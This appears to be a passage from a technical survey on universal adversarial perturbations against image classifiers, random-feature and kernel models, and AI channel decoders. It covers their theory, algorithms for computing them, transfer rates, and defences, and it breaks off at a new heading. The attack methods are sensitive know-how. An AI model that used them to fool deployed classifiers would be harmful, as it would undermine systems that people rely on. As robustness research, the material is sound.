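Replacing the remainder with independent noise can fail at quadratic scaling, where the problem's other sizes grow like d², according to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025). The quadratic part of the remainder then has structure that independent noise lacks.

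### A step of 2% of the input's length

When d = 10,000, inputs have length about 100. If the output is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and entirely linear, β has length 1, and a step δ of length 2 along −β lowers the output by exactly 2 at every input. This flips the prediction for inputs whose output was between 0 and 2, which are about 95% of the inputs predicted positive. As with a linear classifier, the step flips no negative predictions, so the perturbation is universal only up to sign, and an attacker has to know the current prediction to choose between δ and −δ.

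Now suppose only half the variance is linear. Then β has length 0.71, the same step lowers the linear part by 1.41, and it flips about 84% of the inputs predicted positive, ignoring fluctuations in the remainder, which are small here. The step moves each v·x by about 0.02, and because r has an average slope of zero, the changes across the k features largely cancel. If we treat the readout as unrelated to the step, R changes by about 0.02.

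An attacker who tailors the perturbation to each input can also exploit the remainder. For the ReLU activation, Hassani and Javanmard showed that the best perturbation of length ε shifts the output by ε times the length of the gradient, up to an error that vanishes as d grows, and that this length is nearly the same at almost every input. Expanding their formula for nearly perpendicular features gives a squared length of about

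‖β‖² + ‖θ‖²/4.

The second term comes from the slopes of the remainder, which point in a different direction at each input. In the half-linear example, the gradient has a length of about 1.37, and its component along the shared direction is 0.71. A step of length 2 tailored to each input shifts the output by 2.7 and flips more than 99% of inputs. A universal step, which is chosen without looking at the input, has to be only about twice as long to shift the output by as much.

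Training points are harder to flip than fresh inputs. With N = 100 and tanh features, outputs at fresh inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.09, but outputs at the training points are exactly +1 or −1. Moving a training point to the decision boundary takes a step of length √(d/N)/s, or about 11, while a step of length 2 flips most fresh inputs on one side of it.

### Even activations and Gaussian kernels

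The argument requires μ1 to be nonzero. If φ(t) = t², then μ1 is zero and the model is a quadratic form f(x) = xᵀBx, whose gradient 2Bx reverses when x becomes −x. To first order, any vector that lowers the output at x raises it by the same amount at −x. So if the data are symmetric about zero, no fixed vector has a first-order effect on the average output.

In the earlier random example, the entries of B have standard deviation 1/d. At d = 10,000, a step of length 1 tailored to the input changes the output by about 2. A typical fixed vector of the same length changes it by about 0.02, increasing it at half of the inputs and decreasing it at the other half.

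This model still has universal perturbations, but they are longer. Expanding the quadratic gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + 2δᵀBx + δᵀBδ,

and the last term does not depend on x. The most negative eigenvalue of B is about −2/√d, or −0.02. A step of length 10 along its eigenvector lowers every output by 2, while the middle term adds a fluctuation of about 0.4. Since the outputs have a standard deviation of 1.4, this flips about 83% of the inputs predicted positive. The length needed grows like d^(1/4) here, whereas it stays constant when the model has a sizeable linear component. All of this concerns a random B. The trained models with φ(t) = t² that Bombari and colleagues simulated had much lower sensitivities, so even tailored attacks on them should need larger steps.

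For the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), the answer depends on the length scale ℓ. On inputs of length √d the kernel equals

K(x, x′) = exp(−d/ℓ²)·exp(x·x′/ℓ²).

The first case is a wide kernel, with ℓ = √d = 100. For two unrelated inputs, x·x′/ℓ² is around 0.01, so the second exponential is very close to 1 + x·x′/d. The next term in its expansion is 200 times smaller than the linear one. A sum of such kernels is therefore nearly a constant plus a linear function with gradient proportional to α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N, and a step of length 2 again flips the predictions for about 95% of the inputs on one side. Rahimi and Recht used cosine and sine features for this kernel. The cosines are even, so the sines supply the whole linear component.

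With a narrow kernel, say ℓ = 5, the exponent x·x′/ℓ² typically varies by about 4 from one training point to the next, which is a factor of 55 in the kernel. A few of the nearest training points then decide the sign of the prediction, and the gradient depends on which points those are. (The size of the output is negligible, below 10^−160 at a typical fresh input, so such a model fits its training labels and predicts almost nothing elsewhere.)

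Universal perturbations persist in this case because of the form of the kernel. Moving x to x + δ multiplies the term of training point i by exp(δ·xᵢ/ℓ²), which does not depend on x, and by a positive factor common to all the terms, which cannot change the sign of the sum. So at any length scale, a given perturbation reweights the training points the same way for every input. Choosing δ along −(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N) shrinks the weights of the positive points and enlarges those of the negative ones.

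With the narrow kernel, one perturbation can still flip many predictions, but it has to be longer. With 1,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions, it needs a length very roughly on the order of 10 to flip the predictions for most inputs on one side. An attack tailored to a single input, which moves it towards a nearby training point of the other class, usually succeeds with a length below 1.

### Trained two-layer ReLU networks

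Networks that train their first layer have no fixed V to expand around, yet the same vector appears. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider two-layer ReLU networks whose weights and biases all train by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The loss is the logistic or the exponential loss. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had shown where such training leads once the network classifies every training point correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for the following problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every training point. (Such a solution need not be the actual minimum.)

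The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to every network that satisfies these conditions. It assumes that the training inputs have length √d, that each class makes up at least a fixed share of them, and that

N ≤ (d + 1)/(3(q + 1)),

where q is the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| over pairs of different training points. Then there is a vector

z = η·(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N), with η > 0,

of length O(√(d/N)), such that subtracting z from any positive training point brings the output to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative one brings it to +1 or above. This is again a universal perturbation up to sign. Both its direction and the order of its length match the step that moves the training points of a random-feature model to the boundary.

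The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training reaches zero loss. Since the direction of z depends only on the data, the same attack works on every network that training might produce from that data. Vardi and colleagues connect this with transferability, the common observation that perturbations computed for one network also cause errors in others.

The condition on N is strict. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular, q is zero and N can be about d/3, which gives a perturbation of constant length. For random inputs, q is of order √d up to a logarithm, so N can only be about √d and the perturbation has length about d^(1/4). At d = 10,000, the condition allows roughly a dozen random training points. A corollary relaxes the condition by applying the assumptions only to the points on the margin, meaning those with yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1. The rest of the dataset can then be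 arbitrarily large and contain clusters, but the conclusion also covers only the points on the margin.

Vardi and colleagues show that a robust network exists for the same training points. It has one neuron per point and classifies them all correctly, and no perturbation shorter than a constant times √d flips any of them. Their simplest example has d training points xᵢ = √d·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate direction, with label +1 for the first half and −1 for the second.

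The robust network has one neuron for each point, with weight vector 2xⱼ/d, bias −1 and output weight yⱼ. Only neuron i is active at xᵢ, and xᵢ lies √d/2 away from the active region of every other neuron, so a shorter perturbation can affect only one term of the output and cannot flip its sign. A second network has weight vectors xⱼ/d and no biases. It also outputs exactly yᵢ at xᵢ but has smaller weights, so the criterion above prefers it. However, each training point now lies on the edge of every other neuron's active region. Take a positive point and add

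(4/d)·(the sum of all negative training points).

This vector has length 2√2. It raises the input of each of the d/2 negative neurons from 0 to 4/d, which lowers the output by 2, from 1 to −1. For d = 10,000, the fragile network fails at a length of 2.8, while the robust one withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. For a linear classifier with a given margin, small weights imply a large distance to the decision boundary, but they do not for these networks.

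The optimality conditions express each neuron's weight vector as a combination of the training points on which that neuron is active. Each point's coefficient has the same sign as its label if the neuron's output weight is positive, and the opposite sign if the output weight is negative. The vector z = y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N has the same signs as the combinations for neurons with positive output weights. Its inner product with yᵢxᵢ is at least about d − Nq, since xᵢ contributes d and each other point subtracts at most q, and the condition on N keeps this positive. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every neuron with a negative one, at every training point.

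A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so raising the input has no effect until it becomes positive. The proof therefore splits the step into two parts. The first brings every negative neuron at least to its threshold, and the second lowers the output by at least 2. The second part can be short because the negative neurons have enough total weight; otherwise, the network could not output −1 on the negative training points. The proof also shows that every training point lies exactly on the margin, so a drop of at least 2 takes a positive point from +1 to −1 or below.

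In experiments, Vardi and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000, and gave them random labels. They trained a network of width 1,000 on d^0.5 to d^1.5 points until the exponential loss fell below 10^−30. The largest datasets had about 32,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, far more than the theorem's condition allows. At least 92% of the points were on the margin, meaning that yᵢf(xᵢ) was within 10% of its smallest value. One vector, built from these points as in the theorem and added or subtracted depending on each point's label, flipped the predictions for all of them at a length well below √d. With N = d training points, the length needed was almost the same for networks of width 100 to 8,000.

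The theorem and these experiments concern only training points. Random labels have no pattern that generalizes, so results with random labels cannot show how such a vector would affect predictions on new data from a real task.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study clustered data, which are closer to real tasks. They prove that gradient descent can make each hidden neuron an average of cluster centres, even though the network could use each cluster's distinguishing feature separately. This averaging makes the network vulnerable to perturbations in the direction opposite to the averaged features. They also found averaging on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and suggest that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust.

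A simple calculation shows why averaging makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose there are C clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d, and the score is the sum of all centres, signed by class and divided by d. Each centre then gets a score of +1 or −1, but the gradient has length √(C/d), so a step of length √(d/C) can move any centre to the boundary. With ten clusters and d = 10,000, this length is 32, while the distance between two centres is 141. The length depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of training points, so extra examples from the same clusters don't change it, and a large dataset no longer causes a difficulty.

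No such formula is available for deep networks, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed universal perturbations to geometric correlations between different parts of the decision boundary.

### When the true label changes as well

A step along −β may change the correct label as well as the prediction. If the labels come from a linear rule w*·x and the model has learned that rule well, β points along w*, and the attack moves inputs into the other class, where the changed prediction is correct.

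The results of Hassani and Javanmard show how much this can distort a measure of robustness. In their setting, y = w*·x plus noise, with w* of length 1, and the score for an attacked input still uses the original y. For attacks of length 1 or more, the adversarially trained model had a higher squared error than a model that always outputs zero, at every width they plotted. But the true function w*·x would also have a higher error than the zero model. With a noise variance of 0.5 and attacks of length 1, its error is 2.6, against 1.5 for the zero model.

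Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two effects. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged. For a linear rule w* and a linear model w, a consistent perturbation has to be perpendicular to w*. One with ℓ2 length at most ε exists at x if and only if

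ε·‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|,

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w*. Without the restriction, the condition has ‖w‖ in place of ‖w⊥‖. Requiring consistency therefore shrinks the attacker's budget by the sine of the angle between the model and the true rule. The best consistent perturbation points along w⊥ at every input, up to sign, so it is universal as well.

In the all-linear example above, suppose that β has a cosine of 0.9 with w*. The step of length 2 along −β still flips 95% of the inputs predicted positive, but it also reverses the true label of 93% of the truly positive inputs. The sine is 0.44, so a consistent step of the same length lowers the output by only 0.87 and flips 62%. Allowing only consistent steps, as the objection requires, therefore reduces the vulnerability at this length, but a longer consistent step can flip as many predictions as the original step.

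How much it removes depends largely on the number of training points. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, with labels given by the sign of w*·x. The cosine between w* and the vector y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N is then about

0.8/√(0.64 + d/N).

With 100 training points in 10,000 dimensions, the cosine is 0.08. A step of length 2 along the vector shifts the true score by 0.16 standard deviations, so nearly all of the attack is consistent. With 100,000 points the cosine is 0.93, and the objection is much stronger. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires few training points relative to d, so under such a linear rule it applies mostly to consistent attacks.

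More data never entirely removes the problem when w* is drawn from a continuous distribution. Vilucchio and colleagues note that even the best possible estimator then stays misaligned at any finite ratio of N to d. If the attacker may use a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's length, the chance that a consistent attack exists at a random input approaches one as d grows. Sparse or discrete weights can be an exception, because enough data may allow exact recovery of w*.

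The analysis extends to a model that stands in for random features. Hidden variables h determine the label, the learner sees x = Fh + u, where F is a matrix and u is noise, and the attacker perturbs h. Here Fᵀθ corresponds to β, u corresponds to the remainder, and consistent attacks exploit the part of Fᵀθ perpendicular to w*. Prior work shows that training on such data is equivalent to training a random-feature model when N, d and the number of features grow in proportion. However, u stays fixed when the attacker changes h, so the analysis leaves out the slopes of the remainder, which a tailored attack on an actual random-feature model can use.

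In this model, more data lowered every error that Vilucchio and colleagues considered. Over the range they plotted, more features lowered the total error under consistent attacks, but the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before a consistent attack and incorrectly after it stayed flat or rose slightly. In the limit of extremely many features, both trends reverse. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed similar trends.

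All these calculations assume a linear true rule and Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. Under those assumptions, a step along w* of 2% of the input's length reverses the true label for 95% of the inputs on one side. But people rarely change their minds about a photograph after a change of that size. An attack on photographs can therefore be consistent without being perpendicular to any particular vector, and the linear condition is of little use for estimating how many such attacks exist.

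## How universal perturbations are computed

In a random-feature model with a linear component, the gradient of that component is β = μ1·Vᵀθ. An attacker who knows the hidden weights V and the readout θ can compute this direction with one matrix product and no data. Deep networks have no such formula, so attackers have to search for a shared direction, usually with a sample of inputs. Their methods differ in how many inputs they use and how much of the model they need to know.

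### One image at a time

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations by correcting a single vector v again and again. Starting from v = 0, their algorithm goes through a sample of images and does the following for each image x:

1. If the model already gives x + v a different label from x, move on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step Δv that takes x + v across the decision boundary.
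3. Replace v with v + Δv. If this exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest vector within the budget.

The passes continue until v fools a chosen share of the sample. Step 2 uses DeepFool, so the attacker needs the model's gradients but not the true labels.

The sample consisted of 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. With perturbations limited to 4% of the average image's ℓ2 length, the fooling rates on new photographs were between 82.0% and 90.3% for the six networks. A random vector of the same length fooled one of them, CaffeNet, on only 10% of photographs. A perturbation computed from just 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The algorithm doesn't look for the shortest universal perturbation, and its result depends on the order of the images. Five different orders gave five vectors whose pairwise cosines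 were at most 0.1.

Such high fooling rates are impossible on a linear classifier with two balanced classes, where the limit is about one half. They are possible on ImageNet because the perturbation moves most images to a few dominant labels, which changes the prediction for images from nearly every class.

The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one for VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, fooled the other five networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images, and the rate was highest on the similar VGG-16. The one for GoogLeNet transferred less well, fooling the others on 39.2% to 46.2% of images.

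### Gradient ascent on the average loss

A more direct method treats the perturbation δ as the only trainable quantity and maximizes

(1/n)·[L(f(x₁ + δ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ + δ), yₙ)],

where L is the loss and yᵢ is the label that the model gives to the clean image xᵢ. This is projected gradient descent with one perturbation shared by all the images, and each update averages the gradients over a small batch.

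Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, credit this formulation to Shafahi and colleagues (2020) and use it as their baseline. With 10,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on pixel values up to 255, it fooled five networks on 86.1% to 96.3% of images. Their rerun of the 2016 algorithm reached only 55.0% to 84.3%. Part of this gap may come from the implementation, because the original paper reported 78.9% for GoogLeNet and the rerun reached 55.0%. But gradient ascent should also do better because each step raises the average over a whole batch, whereas the 2016 algorithm's correction for one image can undo progress on others.

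### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, attacked a hidden layer instead of the final prediction. The Jacobian J(x) of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes the layer's output by about J(x)δ, so they looked for a single δ that makes this change large across a batch of images.

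If one measures both δ and the change by Euclidean length, the solution is a standard object. Stack the Jacobians of all the images into one tall matrix J. The best δ is its top right singular vector, which is the direction that J stretches most. For an ℓ∞ budget, Khrulkov and Oseledets instead maximized the sum of the tenth powers of the entries of Jδ, using the update

δ ← sign(Jᵀψ(Jδ)),

where ψ raises each entry to the ninth power and keeps its sign. Repeating this update and scaling the result to the budget gives the perturbation. For VGG-19 and 64 images, J would take up about 30 terabytes, but automatic differentiation can compute the products with J and Jᵀ without ever storing it.

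With 64 images and the same ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was 56%. A run that reached about 60% took roughly a minute, while the 2016 algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached about 20%. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the perturbations computed for those networks.

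The attacker has to choose the layer by trial and error. On VGG-19, the fooling rate ranged from 33% to 60% across four layers, and the layer with the largest singular value did not give the highest rate. This can happen because the objective measures only the change in the hidden layer, and the attacker assumes that a large change there will tend to alter the predicted label.

### Why the top singular vector finds a shared direction

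Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) simplified the method in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They run any per-input attack on a few inputs, scale each perturbation to length 1, stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix G, and take its top right singular vector. This requires no access to hidden layers beyond what the per-input attack needs.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose that each of n unit gradients has the form

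gᵢ = a·u + √(1 − a²)·wᵢ,

where u is a unit vector common to all of them and the wᵢ are independent random unit vectors perpendicular to u. The top right singular vector is the unit vector v that maximizes

(g₁·v)² + … + (gₙ·v)².

When v = u, every term equals a², so the sum is n·a². When v is perpendicular to u, only the noise contributes. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so v can align well with one of the wᵢ but not with many, and the sum stays below about (1 − a²)·(1 + √(n/d))². With a = 0.5, n = 64 and d = 10,000, the sum is 16 along the common direction u and at most about 0.9 when v is perpendicular to u.

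The singular vector still picks up a little noise. When n is much smaller than d, its cosine with u is about

a/√(a² + (1 − a²)/n),

which is 0.98 here. A single gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with u, and 16 gradients give 0.92.

The average of the gᵢ would work equally well in this example, but it fails if the signs differ. The gradient of the loss points along −∇f for a positive input and along +∇f for a negative one, so with two balanced classes the common parts cancel in the average. The sum above avoids this cancellation because its terms are squared. Subtracting the average before computing singular vectors, as in ordinary principal component analysis, removes the common part when the signs agree.

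In a random-feature model, the common part is β, and the noise comes from the slopes of the remainder. In the earlier ReLU example, where half the variance was linear, the gradient had length 1.37 and its common part had length 0.71, so a = 0.52. Even an attacker who doesn't know V or θ can therefore recover β almost perfectly from 64 gradients. If the model has far more features than dimensions, nearly all of the gradient at a fresh input is β, so a single gradient is enough.

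With φ(t) = t², the gradients have no common part. For the random quadratic model f(x) = xᵀBx, the average of the gradients' outer products is 4B², so the singular vectors approach the eigenvectors of B as more gradients are used. The top eigenvector accounts for only 4/d of the gradients' squared length, or 0.04% when d is 10,000, which is too little to detect above the noise with 64 gradients.

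On real networks, the singular-vector method of Kamath and colleagues is quick but weak. With 64 ImageNet images and perturbations of 14% of the average image's length, it fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 on 24% to 38% of images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well with the same 64 images. At a length of 4%, the singular vectors fooled the networks on only 9% to 13% of images, while the 2016 algorithm had exceeded 80% at that relative length using 10,000 images. Kamath and colleagues found that 1,024 images gave no better singular vectors than 64, so more images don't close this gap. The estimate has already settled at 64 images, but the direction that aligns best with the per-input attacks differs from the one that changes the most labels.

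### Universal attacks on channel decoders

The same methods work on signals. A channel decoder reconstructs a transmitted message from a noisy signal. A universal perturbation of that signal could represent persistent interference or a hardware distortion. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) attacked two transformer-based decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT. They used gradient ascent on the average loss, and the top principal component of the gradients, computed without subtracting the mean. Decoders contain hard steps such as taking signs, so the attacks average the loss over small random noise to get usable gradients.

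This smoothing also leads to a short derivation of the spectral method. If qᵢ is the gradient at input i and C bounds how fast the gradients change, then moving a distance t along a unit vector v raises the smoothed loss by at least

t·(v·qᵢ) − C·t²/2.

The best t makes this (v·qᵢ)²/(2C). The v that maximizes the average of this value over the inputs is the top eigenvector of the average of qᵢqᵢᵀ. Since the size and sign of t can differ between inputs, the derivation justifies a shared direction but not a single fixed vector.

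On a code with 49-bit frames, at the highest signal quality tested, CrossMPT failed on about one frame in 50,000. Random noise of the same size as the attacks raised this to one in 9,800, the universal perturbation from gradient ascent to one in 640, and a perturbation tailored to each signal to one in 26. At the two lower signal qualities, the principal component did slightly more damage than gradient ascent for both decoders and all four codes.

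The size of these perturbations is unclear because Lei and colleagues describe the budget both as 0.1% of the signal's norm and as 0.1% of its energy, and the latter would be about 3% of the norm. They also found that attacks transferred well between the two AI decoders but poorly to conventional decoders based on belief propagation.

### Attacks that need few images or none

Gradient ascent depends heavily on sample size. With 500 images instead of 10,000, its fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell from 90.3% to 18.9%. Zhang and colleagues address this by making the training problem harder. For each batch, they adjust a copy of the model's weights to lower the loss on the clean images, adjust the images to lower it further, and then update δ to raise the loss. They discard the adjustments after each batch and allow larger ones as training goes on. The perturbation must therefore fool models and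 images that are harder to fool than the originals, which makes it less likely to overfit a small sample.

With 10,000 images, this improved the average over five networks only slightly, to 95.9% from 95.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. But with 500 images, it reached 83.9% on ResNet-152, and its average over all pairs of source and target networks was 12.1 percentage points higher than that earlier method's. The computation for VGG-16 took 2 hours and 21 minutes, about five times as long as plain gradient ascent.

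In *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, Yan and Tian (2025) used no images at all. Activations such as ReLU never enlarge the difference between two inputs, so only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation. For each linear layer W_k, they compute the top right singular vector v_k. They then follow a perturbation through the layers, with δ₁ = δ and δ_{k+1} = W_kδ_k, and choose δ to maximize

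|δ₁·v₁| + |δ₂·v₂| + …

within the budget. The argument is only a heuristic, because the singular values give an upper limit on the amplification and the activations may remove much of it.

In a random-feature model, the attack would give the right answer. The second layer is the readout θ, whose only singular vector is θ/‖θ‖. Its term in the sum is therefore |δ·Vᵀθ|/‖θ‖, which is largest when δ points along β. If the model has many more features than dimensions and few training points, this term is larger than the first-layer term by a factor of roughly √(k/d). The attack needs no data because the trained readout contains the information it needs from the training set.

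The table compares the methods on VGG-19 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The figures for gradient ascent and for the 2016 algorithm with 500 images come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Images used | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 10,000 | 77.8% |
| 2016 algorithm | 500 | 26.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 10,000 | 92.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 500 | 65.5% |
| Singular vector of a hidden layer | 64 | 60% |
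| Dynamic max-min | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| Dynamic max-min | 500 | 96.6% |
| Data-free | 0 | 92.3% |

The data-free attack did much worse on ResNet-152 (65.5%) and GoogLeNet (60.4%). It did best when the search started from an input with ImageNet's average colours, which contains a little information about the data. Starting from uniform noise instead lowered the rate on VGG-16 from 93.4% to 80.4%. Yan and Tian write in their abstract that an attacker who knows only half of the linear layers loses just 4%. This holds for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but on VGG-16 the rate fell from 93.4% to 67.1%.

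### When a universal perturbation must exist

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves two theorems that guarantee success based on the geometry of the decision boundary, one for flat boundaries and one for curved boundaries. Both assume that all inputs are the same distance from the boundary and measure length in units of that distance.

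Suppose that near each input the boundary is roughly a plane, and that the perpendiculars to these planes all lie in a subspace of dimension m. Then there is a vector v of length at most √(e·m)/p, where e ≈ 2.718, such that x + v or x − v gets a new label for at least a fraction 1 − p of inputs. The proof uses a random v from the subspace. A random unit vector in m dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/√m with any given perpendicular, so a length of a few times √m is enough for most inputs. A random vector in the whole d-dimensional input space would need a length of about √d.

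A linear classifier with two classes has m = 1, and one with C classes has m of at most C − 1. The bound is loose, since with two classes and p = 0.1 it allows a length of 16.5 when 1 is enough. It also only partly explains deep networks. When the 2016 paper collected the perpendiculars for CaffeNet, a random vector from the span of their top 100 singular vectors fooled 38% of images, compared with 10% for an arbitrary random vector and 85% for the algorithm's own perturbation.

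**Curved boundaries.** If the boundary bends towards the data along v, then moving along v in either direction will cross it, and one fixed vector can work without a choice of sign. Suppose this holds with curvature at least κ for most directions v in an m-dimensional subspace. The theorem then gives a universal perturbation of length at most

√(2·log(2/p)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

which fools all but a fraction p of inputs, plus a further fraction for the directions without enough curvature. For illustration, m = 100, κ = 0.01 and p = 0.1 give a length of about 35, where the flat bound would be 165. The universal perturbations of the quadratic model with φ(t) = t² work in the same way.

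To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the most curved directions of a small network, LeNet, from 100 CIFAR-10 images. Random vectors from the resulting subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to reach a similar rate. Vectors from the span of the perpendiculars fooled it on a smaller share. So curvature appears to matter most for this network, whereas the flat theorem with m = 1 is the relevant one for a random-feature model with a large linear component.

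### Bounds for low-dimensional perturbations

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced these conditions on the boundary with quantities that one can estimate from a model's outputs and gradients. They consider inputs that a two-class model predicts as positive and define the margin as f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the distance to the boundary if f is linear. The attacker may only use perturbations from a subspace, and α is the share of the gradient's length that lies in it. Suppose the gradient has length at least b and changes by at most t within distance ε. Then the share of positive inputs that some perturbation of length ε in the subspace can flip is at least

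P(margin ≤ (α − t/b)·ε),

minus the fraction of inputs at which the requirements on α or b fail.

If the subspace in the half-linear ReLU example is the line along β, then α = 0.52. If we ignore the change in the gradient, a step of length 2 flips at least 84% of positive inputs, which agrees with the earlier direct calculation. The theorem of Kamath and colleagues is much weaker here because it uses only the average squared alignment, 0.27, and so cannot guarantee more than 27% even for very long steps.

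The bound also explains why attackers who can only query a model often succeed within a small random subspace. A random subspace of dimension m has α ≈ √(m/d). For a linear classifier with d = 10,000, a perturbation 10% as long as the input, restricted to a random 100-dimensional subspace, flips about 68% of the positive inputs.

Dohmatob and colleagues applied their bound to ReLU networks with random hidden weights, including random-feature models, and to two-layer networks in the lazy regime. For random-feature models, this comes close to a theorem on universal perturbations, but with three limitations:

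- It assumes that the subspace aligns with the gradients. In a random-feature model, the linear component can supply this alignment, but the theorem does not prove it.
- It requires enormous widths. If the unstated constant is 1, a two-layer network whose width equals its input dimension would need more than 10^200 neurons.
- Dohmatob and colleagues state it for any readout, including a fitted one, but their lower bound on the gradient cannot hold for all readouts at once. When more than d features are active at an input, some readouts make the gradient there vanish, and a fitted readout depends on the random weights. The formula of Hassani and Javanmard suggests that fitted ReLU models do satisfy such a bound, at least when N, k and d grow in proportion.

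They also ran simulations on a fitted random-feature model with 784 inputs and 100 ReLU features. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of 1,000 gradient directions was far above the others, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget. The matrix was centred, so it left out the average gradient. For a linear classifier, this matrix would be zero even though a perfect universal direction exists. The fooling rate along a line also allows a different sign and step length for each input, so it can be higher than the rate for one fixed vector.

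### Defences

One defence is to train on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs, perturbing each image with probability one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before. When they repeated the procedure on the retrained network, the rate rose to 80.0%. One possible explanation, from the 2017 analysis, is that a subspace of curved directions contains many very different universal perturbations, so a network that resists ten of them is still vulnerable to the rest.

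Cleaning the inputs works better in some cases. Zhang and colleagues' attack had an average fooling rate of 80.1% against JPEG compression, 50.9% against a trained purification network and 39.7% against a method that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Two weaker attacks scored almost the same against the diffusion method, 37.8%, so the purification itself may cause some of the label changes. Simple filters were less reliable against the data-free attack. On VGG-16, strong JPEG compression lowered its fooling rate from 93.4% to 49.4%, but a median filter left it at 78.1%.

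Two of the papers suggest changing the training objective, though neither tested this. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest penalizing large Jacobians in the early layers, and the 2017 analysis proposes suppressing the shared curved directions. The equivalent for a random-feature model would be a penalty on ‖Vᵀθ‖. This would shrink β and lengthen the universal perturbation, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn any linear relationship between the inputs and the labels.

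## How robust kernel and random-feature classifiers are in experiments

When Yadav and colleagues attacked random-feature classifiers on images, the wider ones were usually more robust. Theory, though, suggests that extra width does little for their robustness. The sensitivity theorem implies that the gradient stays steep at any width, and Hassani and Javanmard derived curves on which extra width makes an adversarially trained model worse. These findings are compatible, but some of the experimental figures may overstate robustness, because an attack can fail on a vulnerable model.

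### Extra width in adversarially trained regression

Hassani and Javanmard fit k random ReLU features to a noisy linear rule w*·x, where w* has length 1 and the inputs x are Gaussian vectors of dimension d. They train adversarially, choosing the readout θ that minimizes the average worst-case squared error over N training points when each input can be moved by up to ε in ℓ2 length. Their theorem describes the limit in which k, N and d grow in proportion.

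Since the best attack shifts the output by ε times the gradient length G, an error of size |y − f(x)| grows to |y − f(x)| + ε·G. Clean errors at fresh inputs are approximately Gaussian. If their root mean square is M, the average squared error under attack is about

M² + 1.6·ε·M·G + ε²·G².

For the true rule with a noise variance of 0.5, M is 0.71 and G is 1, so an attack of length 0.1 raises the error from 0.5 to 0.62. The theorem gives the corresponding error for the trained model as the solution of an optimization problem over a few scalar variables. Its predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent with d = 100 and N = 300.

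The effect of width depends on the strength of the attack. With N = 3d and almost no attack, the error peaks at width k = N and is lowest at infinite width. With noise-free labels and attacks of length up to 0.5, the best width is finite, though still above N. With attacks of length 1 or more, the error rises to a peak somewhere above k = N and then falls, but a model that always outputs zero does better at every width. Even with far more data, the error rose with width over the whole plotted range in one setting with ε = 0.1 and N equal to 100 or 1,000 times d.

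A likely reason is that the true rule is linear. Once k is a few times d, the features can represent that rule well, and further features mainly give the model more ways to fit noise. Adversarial training penalizes the resulting steeper gradient, but it balances this penalty against training error, which a wide model can make misleadingly small. Hassani and Javanmard likewise point out that a smaller model, which leaves some training error, may have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

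### Kernel classifiers on images

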